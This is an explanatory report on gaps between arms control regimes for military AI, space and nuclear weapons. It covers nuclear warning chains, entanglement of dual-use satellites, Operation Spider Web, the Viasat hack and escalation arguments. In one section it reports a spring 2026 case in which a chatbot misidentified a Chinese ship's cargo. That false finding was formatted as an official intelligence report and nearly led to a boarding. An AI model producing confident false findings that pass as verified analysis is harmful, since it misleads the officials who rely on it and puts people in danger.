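# Governing military AI, space and nuclear weapons: the separate agreements and the risks that fall between them

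## What arms control is, and how AI, satellites and nuclear forces are connected

Arms control is agreed restraint between rivals in building, testing, deploying or using weapons. The strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined it more broadly, as any military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for (quoted in Chyba, 2020, *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*).

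Governments have mostly practised arms control one domain at a time. A domain is an area of military activity or technology with its own rules and negotiating forum, such as nuclear weapons, outer space, cyber operations or artificial intelligence (AI). A single-domain agreement regulates only one of these, but military equipment spans several. A warning of nuclear attack can start at a satellite, pass through software and networks that a hacker might reach, and end with a head of state who has minutes to decide how to respond. So a government can keep all its commitments on nuclear weapons and still make nuclear war more likely through what it does in orbit or on a computer network.

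### Treaties, pledges and confidence-building measures

An arms control agreement can be a treaty, which creates obligations under international law, or a political commitment, which is a public promise without legal force. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped the long-range nuclear weapons each side could deploy until the treaty expired in February 2026. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a political commitment in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. No legal framework binds nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop, according to *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026).

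A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, usually voluntary, that makes military activity easier for a rival to interpret. For example, a government that announces a missile test in advance keeps its missiles but avoids alarming radar crews in neighboring countries. The categories overlap a little, because negotiators can also write a requirement to give such notice into a treaty.

Verification means checking whether the parties are keeping the agreement. Inspectors can visit bases, and governments can exchange data. Each side can also watch the other with its own satellites and remote sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. New START provided for all three.

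How well verification works depends heavily on the technology. Chyba argues that no state can develop even a barely credible defence against long-range missiles without tests that its main rivals can observe. Progress in AI or cyber weapons, by contrast, may stay hidden, short of espionage, until somebody uses the result, and perhaps even after that. Rivals who cannot see what the other side has are likely to assume the worst. Chyba concludes that formal arms control still looks technically possible for some new weapons, though politically difficult. It is harder for "enabling technologies" such as AI, which are not weapons themselves but are used in many, because they are poorly suited to any agreement that depends on effective verification. This is probably part of why diplomacy on military AI has produced pledges but no treaty limits.

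### Strategic stability

Much nuclear arms control aims at strategic stability, a term with no single accepted definition. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses a common two-part definition. Crisis stability means that no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and arms race stability means that no state has an incentive to build up its nuclear forces.

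Chyba's definition of crisis stability also requires the situation to withstand mistakes, such as false information or a breakdown in command. This matters because much of the worry about AI and satellites concerns leaders who do not want to start a nuclear war but misread what is happening.

Stability also depends on where a state puts a weapon. Chyba gives the example of a missile that carries several warheads. In a fixed silo, the missile invites attack because an enemy might destroy many warheads by using one or two of its own. An enemy cannot target the same missile on a submarine it cannot find, though the extra warheads may still make a rival more afraid of an overwhelming first strike.

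### From a missile launch to a leader's decision

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders. Cortino and Murphy count more than 250 components in the American system. It must always let the President launch, even during an attack, and it must never allow a launch by accident or without the President's authority. Meeting either requirement makes the other harder to meet. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner's *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (2025), China's system is simpler and has less Cold War hardware, and India and Pakistan keep their command hubs close to their political centres.

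In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, reconstructed the steps the United States would follow in a Russian missile attack. In his timeline, an infrared satellite detects the rising missile's hot exhaust about one minute after launch and sends the data to several command centres at once. By minute four, warning crews at NORAD (the joint US-Canadian air defence command) and Strategic Command (which is responsible for US nuclear forces) must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America. If their confidence is medium or high, staff notify the President and call whichever advisers they can reach into an emergency conference. The head of Strategic Command then has about a minute to brief the President on the threat, the options and the likely deaths in Russia.

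Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight, between minutes ten and fifteen. They track the object itself rather than its heat, so a reflection or fault that misleads an infrared sensor should not affect the radar. The US military calls this "dual phenomenology", the use of two independent sources based on different physical principles. A data-fusion system combines them into one assessment of whether an attack is under way, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains. A U.S. Senate print of 1980 already describes the same two steps, infrared and then radar.

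The President has until about minute seventeen to decide, and then proves their identity with codes. The Pentagon's war room sends a launch order half the length of a tweet. Crews authenticate it and unlock their weapons. Land-based missiles start leaving their silos at minute twenty-two, about five minutes before the first Russian warheads arrive.

Saltini and colleagues write that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent kinds of sensor have detected a threat. In Blair's timeline, however, the President has already joined the call and heard the strike options before the radars report. The two accounts are consistent if "alert" means a confirmed attack rather than the first call, but then the conference can open based on satellite detection alone.

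Blair's figures are estimates for one scenario. A Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority gives similar ones. A missile would take around thirty minutes to arrive from Russian territory, and perhaps half that from a submarine near the coast. Some analysts estimate that the President, who needs nobody's consent to order a launch, would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and choose.

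A president does not have to launch within those minutes. Bombers can take off early and submarines would probably survive an attack, so retaliation could wait. Critics of the prompt-launch option argue that keeping it risks a war by mistake, since the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War. Its defenders reply that a president can always delay, and that advisers today would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack. That reply is reasonable if a false warning looks doubtful, but one that looks convincing is a harder case.

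Past false alarms ended well because people checked them. In 1980 a failed computer chip caused American command posts to display random numbers of incoming missiles. Officers convened a threat assessment conference, looked at the raw data from the warning sensors and found no launches, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. In 1983 the Soviet Union's new, partly automated satellite system falsely reported an American missile attack. In January 1995 a research rocket fired from Norway probably set off automated alarms at Russian radar sites, and President Boris Yeltsin took part in assessing the warning, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000). Western analysts worried that the episode exposed a failure of Russian command and control, but Russian experts answered that the system had worked.

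### Where AI, satellites and cyber operations come in

Automation has been part of nuclear weapons systems for decades, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) notes. Software already compares sensor readings with preset thresholds and raises an alert when a heat signature or a flight path exceeds them. Newer AI, which learns patterns from data, could enter the chain in three places:

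- In strategic warning, it could merge satellite, radar and other data faster than existing tools and help tell warheads from decoys.
- In decision support, which covers the assessment and the conference, it could summarise the situation and recommend courses of action.
- In targeting, it could keep re-ranking targets and strike options as new intelligence arrives.

Saltini and colleagues infer part of this from official hints, because much of NC3 is classified.

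Software that recognises an attack or dismisses a false alarm sooner would give leaders more time to decide. Su and colleagues raise two problems with using it. There have been very few nuclear crises, so developers have little real data on which to train a system for the next one. Operators may also come to accept whatever the machine recommends, a habit known as automation bias. Strategic Command has promised to keep a human "in the loop", though states disagree about what human control requires. Even with a human in the loop, the person who decides will depend on information that software has put together. The officers of 1980 could compare their screens with the raw data. It is much less clear whether their successors could do so in the time available, with a system whose reasoning nobody can easily inspect.

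The chain uses satellites at two points. Infrared satellites make the first detection, and a separate group of hardened communications satellites helps carry messages between the President, the commanders and the forces. Telephone lines, undersea cables and airborne command posts offer other routes, so losing some satellites would not necessarily cut the President off. Cortino and Murphy write that experts often question how well these links would survive a real attack.

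A cyber operation could do harm at almost any stage, for example by falsifying sensor data, disrupting an order or corrupting the examples from which an AI system learns. An intrusion can cause trouble even if it damages nothing. Chyba observes that a state that discovers a foreign intruder in its command network may be unable to tell whether the purpose is to spy, gain an advantage in a conventional war or prepare for a nuclear first strike.

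### Entanglement and compound risk

The last of those ambiguities grows when nuclear and conventional forces share the same equipment. This sharing is called entanglement, a term that also covers the exposure of nuclear systems to non-nuclear attack. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists convenience, lower cost and flexibility among the reasons militaries now use early-warning and communications systems for conventional operations too.

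A 2011 US Strategic Command instruction, since released under freedom-of-information law, shows how much equipment regional and strategic missile warning can share. The same infrared satellites and ground stations feed both systems, although their priorities are nearly opposite, as Hayes (2026) explains in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*. Commanders in a regional war want to hear about short-range missiles as fast as possible and accept more false reports. Strategic warning, which may lead to a nuclear decision, has to be almost free of error. A technical fault or cyber intrusion in the shared equipment could affect both systems. The military may have replaced some of these procedures since 2011. An enemy who attacked such satellites to win a conventional battle would also be attacking the nuclear warning system, and the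 analyst James Acton has described several ways this could lead to escalation.

This is an example of a compound risk, a danger that arises when several technologies affect one another and that differs from the sum of the dangers each poses alone. Suppose, for comparison, that a patient takes two drugs prescribed by different doctors. If the drugs work independently, the patient's total risk is the sum of the two risks, and each doctor can manage their own part. But some drugs slow the body's removal of others, so an ordinary dose can build up into an overdose even though both doctors stayed within the limits for what they prescribed. Stricter limits on each drug might help a little, but having someone review both prescriptions together would help most.

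To destroy a mobile missile launcher, an attacker must find it and hit it before it moves, so a sensor network and a very fast weapon are each of little use without the other. The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies in the *Texas National Security Review* warns that AI-enabled surveillance, long-range autonomous systems and very fast munitions could together put even mobile missiles and submarines at some additional risk. The threatened state might then adopt a policy of launching on warning, before enemy warheads land. It would then depend even more on the warning chain, which uses shared satellites and is exposed to hackers.

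Interactions between technologies can also reduce danger. A radar makes a faulty satellite less dangerous, and the same *Introduction* suggests that AI might help leaders identify real signals in a crisis and that good cyber defence protects their communications. Each analysis therefore has to show how one technology changes the effect of the other, and whether that raises or lowers the danger, not just that the two interact.

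Four questions help to find out whether an agreement deals with such effects:

1. What does it limit?
2. Whom does it bind?
3. How can the parties check compliance?
4. Which technology outside the agreement could undo its purpose?

New START limited the deployed long-range nuclear weapons and launchers of the United States and Russia. The two countries verified compliance through inspections, data exchange and their own satellites. The treaty did not limit the sensors and software that might one day track a mobile missile or a submarine. If either country had made a breakthrough in tracking, both could have stayed within every numerical limit while the weapons that one of them relied on for retaliation became easier to destroy.

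## Operation Spider Web and other recent operations that crossed domains

New START limited Russia's heavy bombers but not the small drones that Ukraine used to attack them in June 2025. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and was never a party to the treaty. It apparently wanted to stop the bombers from launching conventional cruise missiles at its cities, but the attack also damaged part of Russia's nuclear force.

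### Operation Spider Web

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) carried out the attack on 1 June 2025, after about eighteen months of planning. Kateryna Bondar reconstructs the method in CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. Ukrainian operatives smuggled about 150 small drones and 300 explosive charges into Russia and hid the drones in wooden cabins on ordinary cargo trucks. They hired Russian drivers, who reportedly did not know what they were carrying, to park near the airfields at set times. The cabin roofs then opened by remote control and 117 drones took off, so close to their targets that air defences could not react in time. The trucks blew up afterwards, leaving Russian investigators less evidence to study.

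The drones struck four airfields. Belaya, in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine, and Olenya, in the Arctic, is about 1,900 km away. Ivanovo, the main base for Russia's A-50 radar planes, and Diaghilevo, where bomber crews train, are much closer. Janes, a defence publisher, lists a fifth target, Ukrainka, where the attack failed because the munitions exploded on the way.

Accounts differ on how much AI was involved. In *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Wan (2026) writes that AI was used to train the drones. CSIS gives a more detailed and cautious account, in which pilots outside Russia flew the drones by live video over Russian mobile phone networks. Because such links lag, the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, which is ordinary automation rather than AI, kept each drone stable between commands.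 The drones probably used AI during the final dive. The SBU studied old Soviet aircraft in a Ukrainian museum and likely used what it learned to train software that recognises weak points, such as fuel tanks and the missile mounts under the wings.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that any drone attacked without a pilot. We Got This Covered, an entertainment site, reported that drones that lost their signal used AI to reach preset targets and detonated automatically. If so, some drones completed their attacks without a pilot, but one report from an entertainment site is weak evidence for such an important claim.

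CSIS puts the price of each drone at $600 to $1,000, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) at around $2,000. At those prices, all 117 would have cost between $70,000 and $234,000, not counting the trucks, the smuggling and a year and a half of staff time. The SBU valued the damage at $7 billion, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Zelensky hails Ukraine’s ‘brilliant operation’ to destroy over 40 Russian military aircraft* (2025). Even if that is ten times too high, the damage was still about 3,000 times the higher estimate of what the drones cost.

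### How much damage the drones did

A satellite photograph published with Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) shows damaged Tu-95 bombers at Belaya, but estimates of the total damage vary widely. Meduza (2025) collected the Ukrainian, NATO and open-source figures. Air Data News relayed what two anonymous US officials told Reuters, and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations described the Russian position.

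| Who made the estimate | Aircraft hit | Destroyed or beyond repair |
|---|---|---|
| SBU and President Volodymyr Zelensky | 41 | About half |
| Senior NATO official | About 40 | At least 10 |
| US officials | Up to 20 | About 10 |
| Early count from open-source photos and videos | 10–13 | No figure |
| Russian defence ministry | "Several" | No figure |

The SBU also claimed to have hit 34 percent of a larger group of aircraft, but news outlets disagree about which group. The Kyiv Independent describes it as the strategic bombers at Russia's main bases. Novaya Gazeta Europe describes it as all of Russia's military aircraft, which cannot be right, because if 41 aircraft are 34 percent, the total is about 120. That is roughly the size of Russia's long-range bomber fleet.

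For nuclear risk, the most important number is how many of the damaged aircraft could carry nuclear weapons. Wan gives an estimate of 10 to 13 bombers, but it comes from an article on the Russian site Pravda.ru. The range also matches the early open-source count of all aircraft confirmed as hit, so someone may have reported that count as the number of nuclear-capable bombers. Another essay by Wan, in *Multi-Domain Escalation Risk*, puts the damage at over 40 strategic bombers, which is probably too high because the Ukrainian total includes A-50 radar planes. Around ten is a reasonable working figure. Russia will struggle to replace these bombers because it no longer builds the Tu-95.

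### How Russia responded

The Russian defence ministry acknowledged the attack, called it terrorism and disputed the extent of the damage. After a phone call with President Vladimir Putin on 4 June, President Donald Trump said Putin had told him he would have to respond. Two days later Russia attacked Ukrainian cities with a large number of conventional missiles and drones, and described the attack as retaliation for Ukrainian "terrorist acts".

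Some Russian experts raised the possibility of a nuclear response and some military bloggers openly called for one, but Wan found no such clamour among officials. Those who wanted one could point to Russia's nuclear doctrine, which since November 2024 has covered aggression by a non-nuclear state with the support of a nuclear-armed state. The doctrine also lists attacks on military sites as possible grounds for nuclear use if losing those sites would disrupt a nuclear response.

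Ukraine reportedly did not tell the United States or anyone else about the operation beforehand. Wan argues that the result could have been catastrophic if Russia had seen it as a deliberate Western attempt to weaken its nuclear forces. The United States could then have faced a nuclear crisis over an attack it had not known about.

### Which rules covered the attack

New START counted the Tu-95 and the Tu-160 as heavy bombers, but not the Tu-22M3, a shorter-range bomber that can also carry nuclear weapons. The treaty therefore covered some of the targets, but it only limited how many of them Russia could deploy. It did not prohibit other countries from attacking them, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Ukraine belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars it from acquiring nuclear weapons but not from destroying another country's bombers with conventional explosives.

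Russia and Ukraine both belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the United Nations treaty under which governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. By June 2025 those talks had produced no binding limits. Even a strict rule might not have covered the Spider Web drones, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, and pilots flew these drones. Any drone that carried on after losing its signal would be harder to classify. In both cases, governments in the talks distinguish weapons by how they choose a target, regardless of whether the target belongs to a nuclear force.

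The United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI in 2023. Ukraine had endorsed it by the time of the attack, but Russia had not. The declaration recommends testing systems before use and training the people who operate them. Ukraine could have followed all of this advice and still hit the bombers. The statement by Biden and Xi on human control did not involve Ukraine or Russia, and it concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

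The law of armed conflict covered the drones, the targets and both parties. Military aircraft at a military base are lawful targets, especially if they are being used to bomb the attacker's cities. The method is more open to question because it endangered civilian drivers without their knowledge and may have involved perfidy. The law prohibits perfidy, which means feigning civilian or other protected status in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy. It is doubtful that hiding the drones in civilian trucks meets that definition, since they were aimed at aircraft. None of these rules concerns nuclear weapons, and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions gives special protection to nuclear power stations but not to nuclear bombers. The only body of rules that covered the whole operation therefore permitted the strikes on the bombers, which created a nuclear risk.

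### The Viasat attack

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began with a cyberattack on a satellite internet network. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before the main assault, hackers attacked KA-SAT, which is owned by the American company Viasat. The Ukrainian military was probably the intended target. The hackers broke into the network's management system on the ground and wiped the memory of tens of thousands of customers' modems, but did not damage the satellite itself.

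Wan notes that the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all attributed the attack to Moscow. Beyond its effects on the Ukrainian army, the attack cut off internet access for civilians and disconnected operators in Germany from about 5,800 wind turbines they controlled remotely. NATO did not treat the disruption as an armed attack, although Germany is a member.

KA-SAT was a commercial network, and there is no public evidence that it carried nuclear warnings or orders, so the attack did not itself endanger anyone's nuclear forces. But it shows that a state will attack satellite communications at the start of a war and that the effects can spread to countries outside it. According to Wan, other cyber operations during the war have triggered false missile alarms. Only one side in this war has nuclear weapons, but Wan cites earlier SIPRI research on how such incidents might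 provoke even nuclear retaliation if both sides had them.

No nuclear treaty applied to a commercial internet service. The autonomous weapons talks and the later AI declaration were not relevant either, since nothing suggests the attack depended on AI. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but does not mention hacking. In 2015 UN members endorsed a voluntary norm against cyber operations that damage critical infrastructure, but it was written for peacetime and has no means of enforcement.

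The law of armed conflict did apply. A network that carries military traffic can be a lawful target, though the attacker has to consider the harm to civilians who share it. Governments disagree about whether disabling equipment without physically damaging it is legally an "attack". Wan describes similar doubts about when such an operation becomes a "use of force", which affects whether a state may strike back, so two governments could reach different answers in good faith during a crisis.

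### AI-made disinformation in the India-Pakistan conflict

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, so their conflict in May 2025 was more dangerous from the start. After a terrorist attack near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India struck what it said were terrorist bases in Pakistan. Mainstream media on both sides then carried false stories about captured territory and successful strikes on strategic targets, and AI-generated content supported some of these stories. General Anil Chauhan, the head of India's armed forces, said the military had spent 15 percent of its time during the operation countering fake news.

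Wan writes that this material could easily have led to an extended conflict, and possibly a direct nuclear confrontation. The evidence for that is weaker than for the other episodes. Wan does not identify a decision that either government made because of a fabricated video, and Chauhan's remark suggests that the Indian military recognised much of the material as false. The episode does show that such material can take up officers' attention when they have more important things to do. More seriously, a convincing film of a burning missile base could create public pressure to retaliate before anyone had checked it, even if the generals knew better.

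Existing rules barely applied to this material. India and Pakistan have not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They have promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, but a fake video of such an attack would not break that promise. The autonomous weapons talks do not cover videos. Neither government had endorsed the Political Declaration, which is about how armed forces use AI, and much of this material came from broadcasters and social media users.

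The law of armed conflict has long allowed ruses of war, and Additional Protocol I gives misinformation as an example. Neither India nor Pakistan is a party to that protocol, but the general rule on ruses is much older.

### The false intelligence report of spring 2026

The most direct case of an AI error affecting a military operation became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). During the US war with Iran that spring, an intelligence report circulating in the American military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

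Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The system combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Officers prepared to intercept the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and called off the operation.

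The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because the usual format made a chatbot's answer look like the work of an analyst who had checked it. Readers might have been suspicious of the same answer if it had been pasted into an email.

CNN's account comes from four anonymous people familiar with the episode. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that two of them described armed personnel preparing to board. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The ship's name, the exact date, the real cargo and the AI system the analyst used remain unknown, according to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*.

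Later coverage retells CNN's story, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) presents the near-war as fact. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for an investigation, but their letter also relies on public reports. It refers to a "potential" AI hallucination and cites a strike on Minab, in Iran, as a second possible AI failure. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* points out that the material the senators released does not independently establish either incident.

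Four sources provide decent support for the central claim that a false AI-assisted report led to preparations for a boarding. The claim that it "almost started a war" is much weaker. It is one person's opinion, and Perfil notes that too little information is public to tell whether a boarding would have led to a clash. The Chinese government might have fired on the boarding party or sent an angry diplomatic note.

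The Non-Proliferation Treaty helps explain why the supposed cargo caused alarm, but it has no procedure for boarding ships. Under the law of naval warfare, a country at war may stop and search a neutral merchant ship if it has reasonable grounds to suspect contraband, and an official-looking intelligence report might well seem to provide those grounds. The autonomous weapons talks did not cover a chatbot that reads cargo manifests. The American and Chinese statement on human control did not cover it either, because nobody was deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon. *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, in The Indian Express, notes that humans made the decision to intercept.

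The Political Declaration comes closest to a rule that would have helped. According to Perfil, it advises that users understand a system's limits and that militaries have ways to detect failures. But the declaration is voluntary, and officials told CNN that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for checking what AI produces. People caught the error by going back to the underlying data, as they had with the false alarm of 1980, this time with aircraft already in the air.

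### The argument that the safeguards worked

None of these events led to nuclear use, and a sceptic could reasonably call that the most important fact about them. Russia lost strategic bombers to a country armed by NATO members, and it responded with conventional weapons. It could limit its response in this way because most of its deployed strategic warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines. India and Pakistan stopped fighting after four days. American officials checked the report before anyone boarded the ship. On this view, leaders are good at telling a serious loss from a threat to national survival, and gaps between agreements matter less in practice than they appear to.

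This argument has some merit. If damage to nuclear forces led almost automatically to nuclear use, Russia would probably have used nuclear weapons after Operation Spider Web in June 2025. Theories of escalation that ignore how strongly leaders want to avoid nuclear war are probably wrong.

But four good outcomes cannot show that the risk is small. If each such event has the same independent probability *p* of leading to nuclear use, the chance that four in a row end safely is (1 − *p*)⁴. Even if *p* were 50 percent, that would happen about 6 percent of the time. Nobody thinks the risk is close to that high, but that judgment comes from what we know about governments, not from counting these cases. To show by counting alone, with 95 percent confidence, that *p* is below 1 percent would take about 300 events without nuclear use. Even a 1 percent risk per event would mean a roughly 40 percent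 chance of at least one nuclear use over fifty events.

The events also differ in how much they show. The Viasat attack and the fake videos do not seem to have brought any government close to a nuclear decision, so their safe endings are weak evidence about what happens when one is close. Spider Web was a more serious test, but it damaged bombers, the part of Russia's nuclear force that Russia could most easily do without. A similar attack on mobile missile launchers or early-warning radars would give Russia more reason to fear that a first strike was coming, so its restraint over the bombers is a poor guide to how it would react.

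## Satellites that serve both conventional and nuclear forces

Losing some bombers does not stop a country from seeing whether missiles are coming, but losing its warning satellites might, so an attack on them could alarm its leaders more than Operation Spider Web alarmed Russia's. The United States has fairly few of the infrared satellites that warn of both nuclear and regional missile attacks and alert its missile defences. Analysts call such satellites dual-use because they have both nuclear and conventional missions. An enemy could have a good conventional military reason to destroy one, and officials in Washington would have to guess whether that was the only reason.

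American officials would have grounds to suspect that an attack on a dual-use satellite was the start of a nuclear war. Stein (2026) writes in *Taking LEO Off the Board* that Soviet and Russian planners have both seen the destruction of American satellites as part of the opening salvo in such a war. Governments also have no shared understanding of what counts as escalation in space. SIPRI's *Parameters to Assess Escalation Risks in Space* (2025) suggests judging an attack by its target, the capability used, the effect and the consequences. The target is hard to judge when a satellite is dual-use, because the attack could be aimed at either conventional or nuclear forces.

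The satellites that matter most for nuclear operations orbit at high altitudes, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021). A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator at about 36,000 km. A satellite in a long, narrow Molniya orbit moves slowly over the Northern Hemisphere at close to 40,000 km, then passes quickly over the Southern Hemisphere. The United States has warning satellites in both kinds of orbit. Its nuclear communications satellites are geostationary, and all of them also carry conventional military traffic.

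### Three ways a conventional attack could escalate

In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) describes three ways a conventional attack on systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces could lead towards nuclear war. He calls them misinterpreted warning, the damage-limitation window and crisis instability.

Misinterpreted warning is a mistake about what the enemy intends. In Acton's main example it would go roughly like this:

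1. Russia and NATO are fighting a conventional war, and American defences are shooting down many of the conventional missiles that Russia fires at targets in Europe.
2. Russia attacks the American warning satellites so that more of its missiles get through.
3. The same satellites would help to defend the United States against a small nuclear strike. Officials in Washington conclude that Russia is clearing the way for one.
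4. The United States acts on that belief. It might threaten to use nuclear weapons, or bomb anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia that it had so far left alone.

If a nuclear war begins, the United States plans to limit the damage to itself by destroying enemy nuclear weapons before launch and intercepting some of the rest. That requires finding mobile missiles and tracking incoming ones, and many of the sensors it uses for both are dual-use. As it loses these sensors, leaders may feel that they must act now or lose the chance to limit damage for good. This "damage-limitation window" can arise even if nobody thinks a nuclear strike is imminent.

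Some readers took this to mean that the American plan would work, so Acton added a preface saying it almost certainly would not, because Russia and China would keep enough weapons to retaliate. He argues that leaders in a large war might still be reluctant to abandon the plan, partly because they might not understand how badly it would fail.

Crisis instability arises when a state fears that it is about to lose its nuclear forces. The United States has little reason to fear this at present, but an American attempt to protect its satellites could make Russia fear it. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, point out that Russia's early-warning radars also track objects in space, which could help Russia aim at American satellites. The United States might therefore bomb those radars. Having lost part of its nuclear warning system, Russia might disperse its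 mobile missiles or put bombers on alert. American officials could mistake these precautions for preparations to use nuclear weapons first.

Losing both its warning satellites and its radars would be worse for Russia than losing either. Russia Matters' *Entanglement* summarises a Russian view that the loss of the satellites might lead Moscow to start the launch sequence for its long-range missiles. Under standard procedures, the launch would probably wait until the radars had confirmed an attack or the enemy had destroyed them. If the United States bombed the radars to protect its own satellites, it could meet the second of these conditions even though no nuclear attack was on the way.

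Acton (2018), in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, considers nuclear threats and deeper conventional strikes more likely than nuclear use. But in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States explicitly said it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command and warning systems.

### Would leaders really escalate?

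Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, think the danger is greatly exaggerated. They argue that most theories of entanglement rest on the idea of "use it or lose it", that a leader who expects to lose nuclear weapons will fire them first. But such a leader has many other choices, including negotiating, retaliating with conventional weapons, sending submarines to sea or moving missiles into tunnels. Launching first against a country that can certainly retaliate would invite the attack the leader wanted to avoid.

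Kroenig and Massa also cite past conflicts. Soviet fighters fought nuclear-capable American bombers during the Korean War, and India used nuclear-capable Mirage jets against Pakistani forces in 1999. In 1991 the American-led coalition wrecked Iraq's command system, yet Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons. Kroenig and Massa add that if entanglement does frighten people, it may make them more careful about what they attack.

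The argument about incentives is strong against the claim that a frightened government would deliberately start a nuclear war, but weaker against the rest of Acton's account. He mostly expects threats, alerts and deeper strikes, and a government could sensibly choose any of these and still leave both sides in more danger. Kroenig and Massa concede that some of these steps, such as putting forces on alert or letting junior commanders launch, might make a nuclear accident more likely.

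The historical cases are weaker evidence because we can learn little from them about what an American president would do after losing several warning satellites in a war with Russia. A bomber that might be carrying a nuclear weapon is frightening, but it does not blind the other side. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that no nuclear-armed state has ever suffered a blinding attack on its command system, and that no two such states have fought a large-scale war.

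Entanglement also deters only those who believe that attacking a satellite used by both conventional and nuclear forces could cause inadvertent escalation. According to Acton and colleagues, Chinese and Russian experts do not generally regard this as a serious risk. A Russian general who is sure that Washington will correctly read an attack on its satellites as conventional will not hold back for fear of nuclear escalation.

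China is a harder case to judge. Li and Zhao, writing separately about Chinese policy, thought the risk was real and growing but somewhat less serious than many foreign experts believe. Kroenig and Massa noted in 2021 that China had no robust early-warning system to support a quick launch. But the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a Pentagon assessment of December 2025 that China now uses large radars and infrared satellites to detect incoming missiles, so that it could strike back before they land. An American attack on those satellites would therefore matter more than it would have in 2021, and China now also has to worry about false alarms.

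### How a lost satellite changes the meaning of an alarm

A numerical example with invented figures can illustrate what Acton calls "misinterpreted warning." Suppose that a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. On a quiet day, leaders think the chance of a nuclear attack is one in a million. If the sensor then raises an alarm, how likely is it that an attack is under way?

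In a million such days, there would be one attack, which the sensor would almost certainly detect, and about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm therefore means only about a 0.1 percent chance of attack, and the right response is to look for a fault.

Now suppose that somebody has just destroyed a warning satellite, and leaders think the chance of a nuclear attack that day is one in 1,000. A million days like this would include 1,000 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 990, and about 999 false alarms. The same alarm from the same sensor now means a chance of about 50 percent. If *p* is the chance that leaders gave to an attack before the alarm, the general formula is:

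chance of attack given an alarm = 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*))

The sensor is as accurate as before, but the leaders' belief about the chance of a nuclear attack has changed, and that belief could be wrong. If the enemy hit the satellite only to help its conventional missiles, the true chance may have hardly changed, and leaders who see a 50 percent chance are badly mistaken. Much of the dispute between Acton and his critics is in effect about *p*. Someone persuaded by Kroenig and Massa might raise *p* only to one in 100,000 after losing a satellite, and would then take the alarm to mean about a 1 percent chance of a nuclear attack.

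A second sensor greatly reduces false alarms if its errors are independent of the first's. Two sensors that each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, will both do so on only one day in a million. This is why operators check infrared satellite data against radar. But if both sets of data pass through one AI classifier, a program that learns from examples to distinguish missiles from everything else, the classifier could make the same mistake with both. The sensors could then raise a joint false alarm as often as one day in 1,000, and the second would add almost no protection.

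| Chance of attack before the alarm | After an alarm from one sensor | After alarms from two independent sensors | After alarms from two sensors that always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 49% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 50% |

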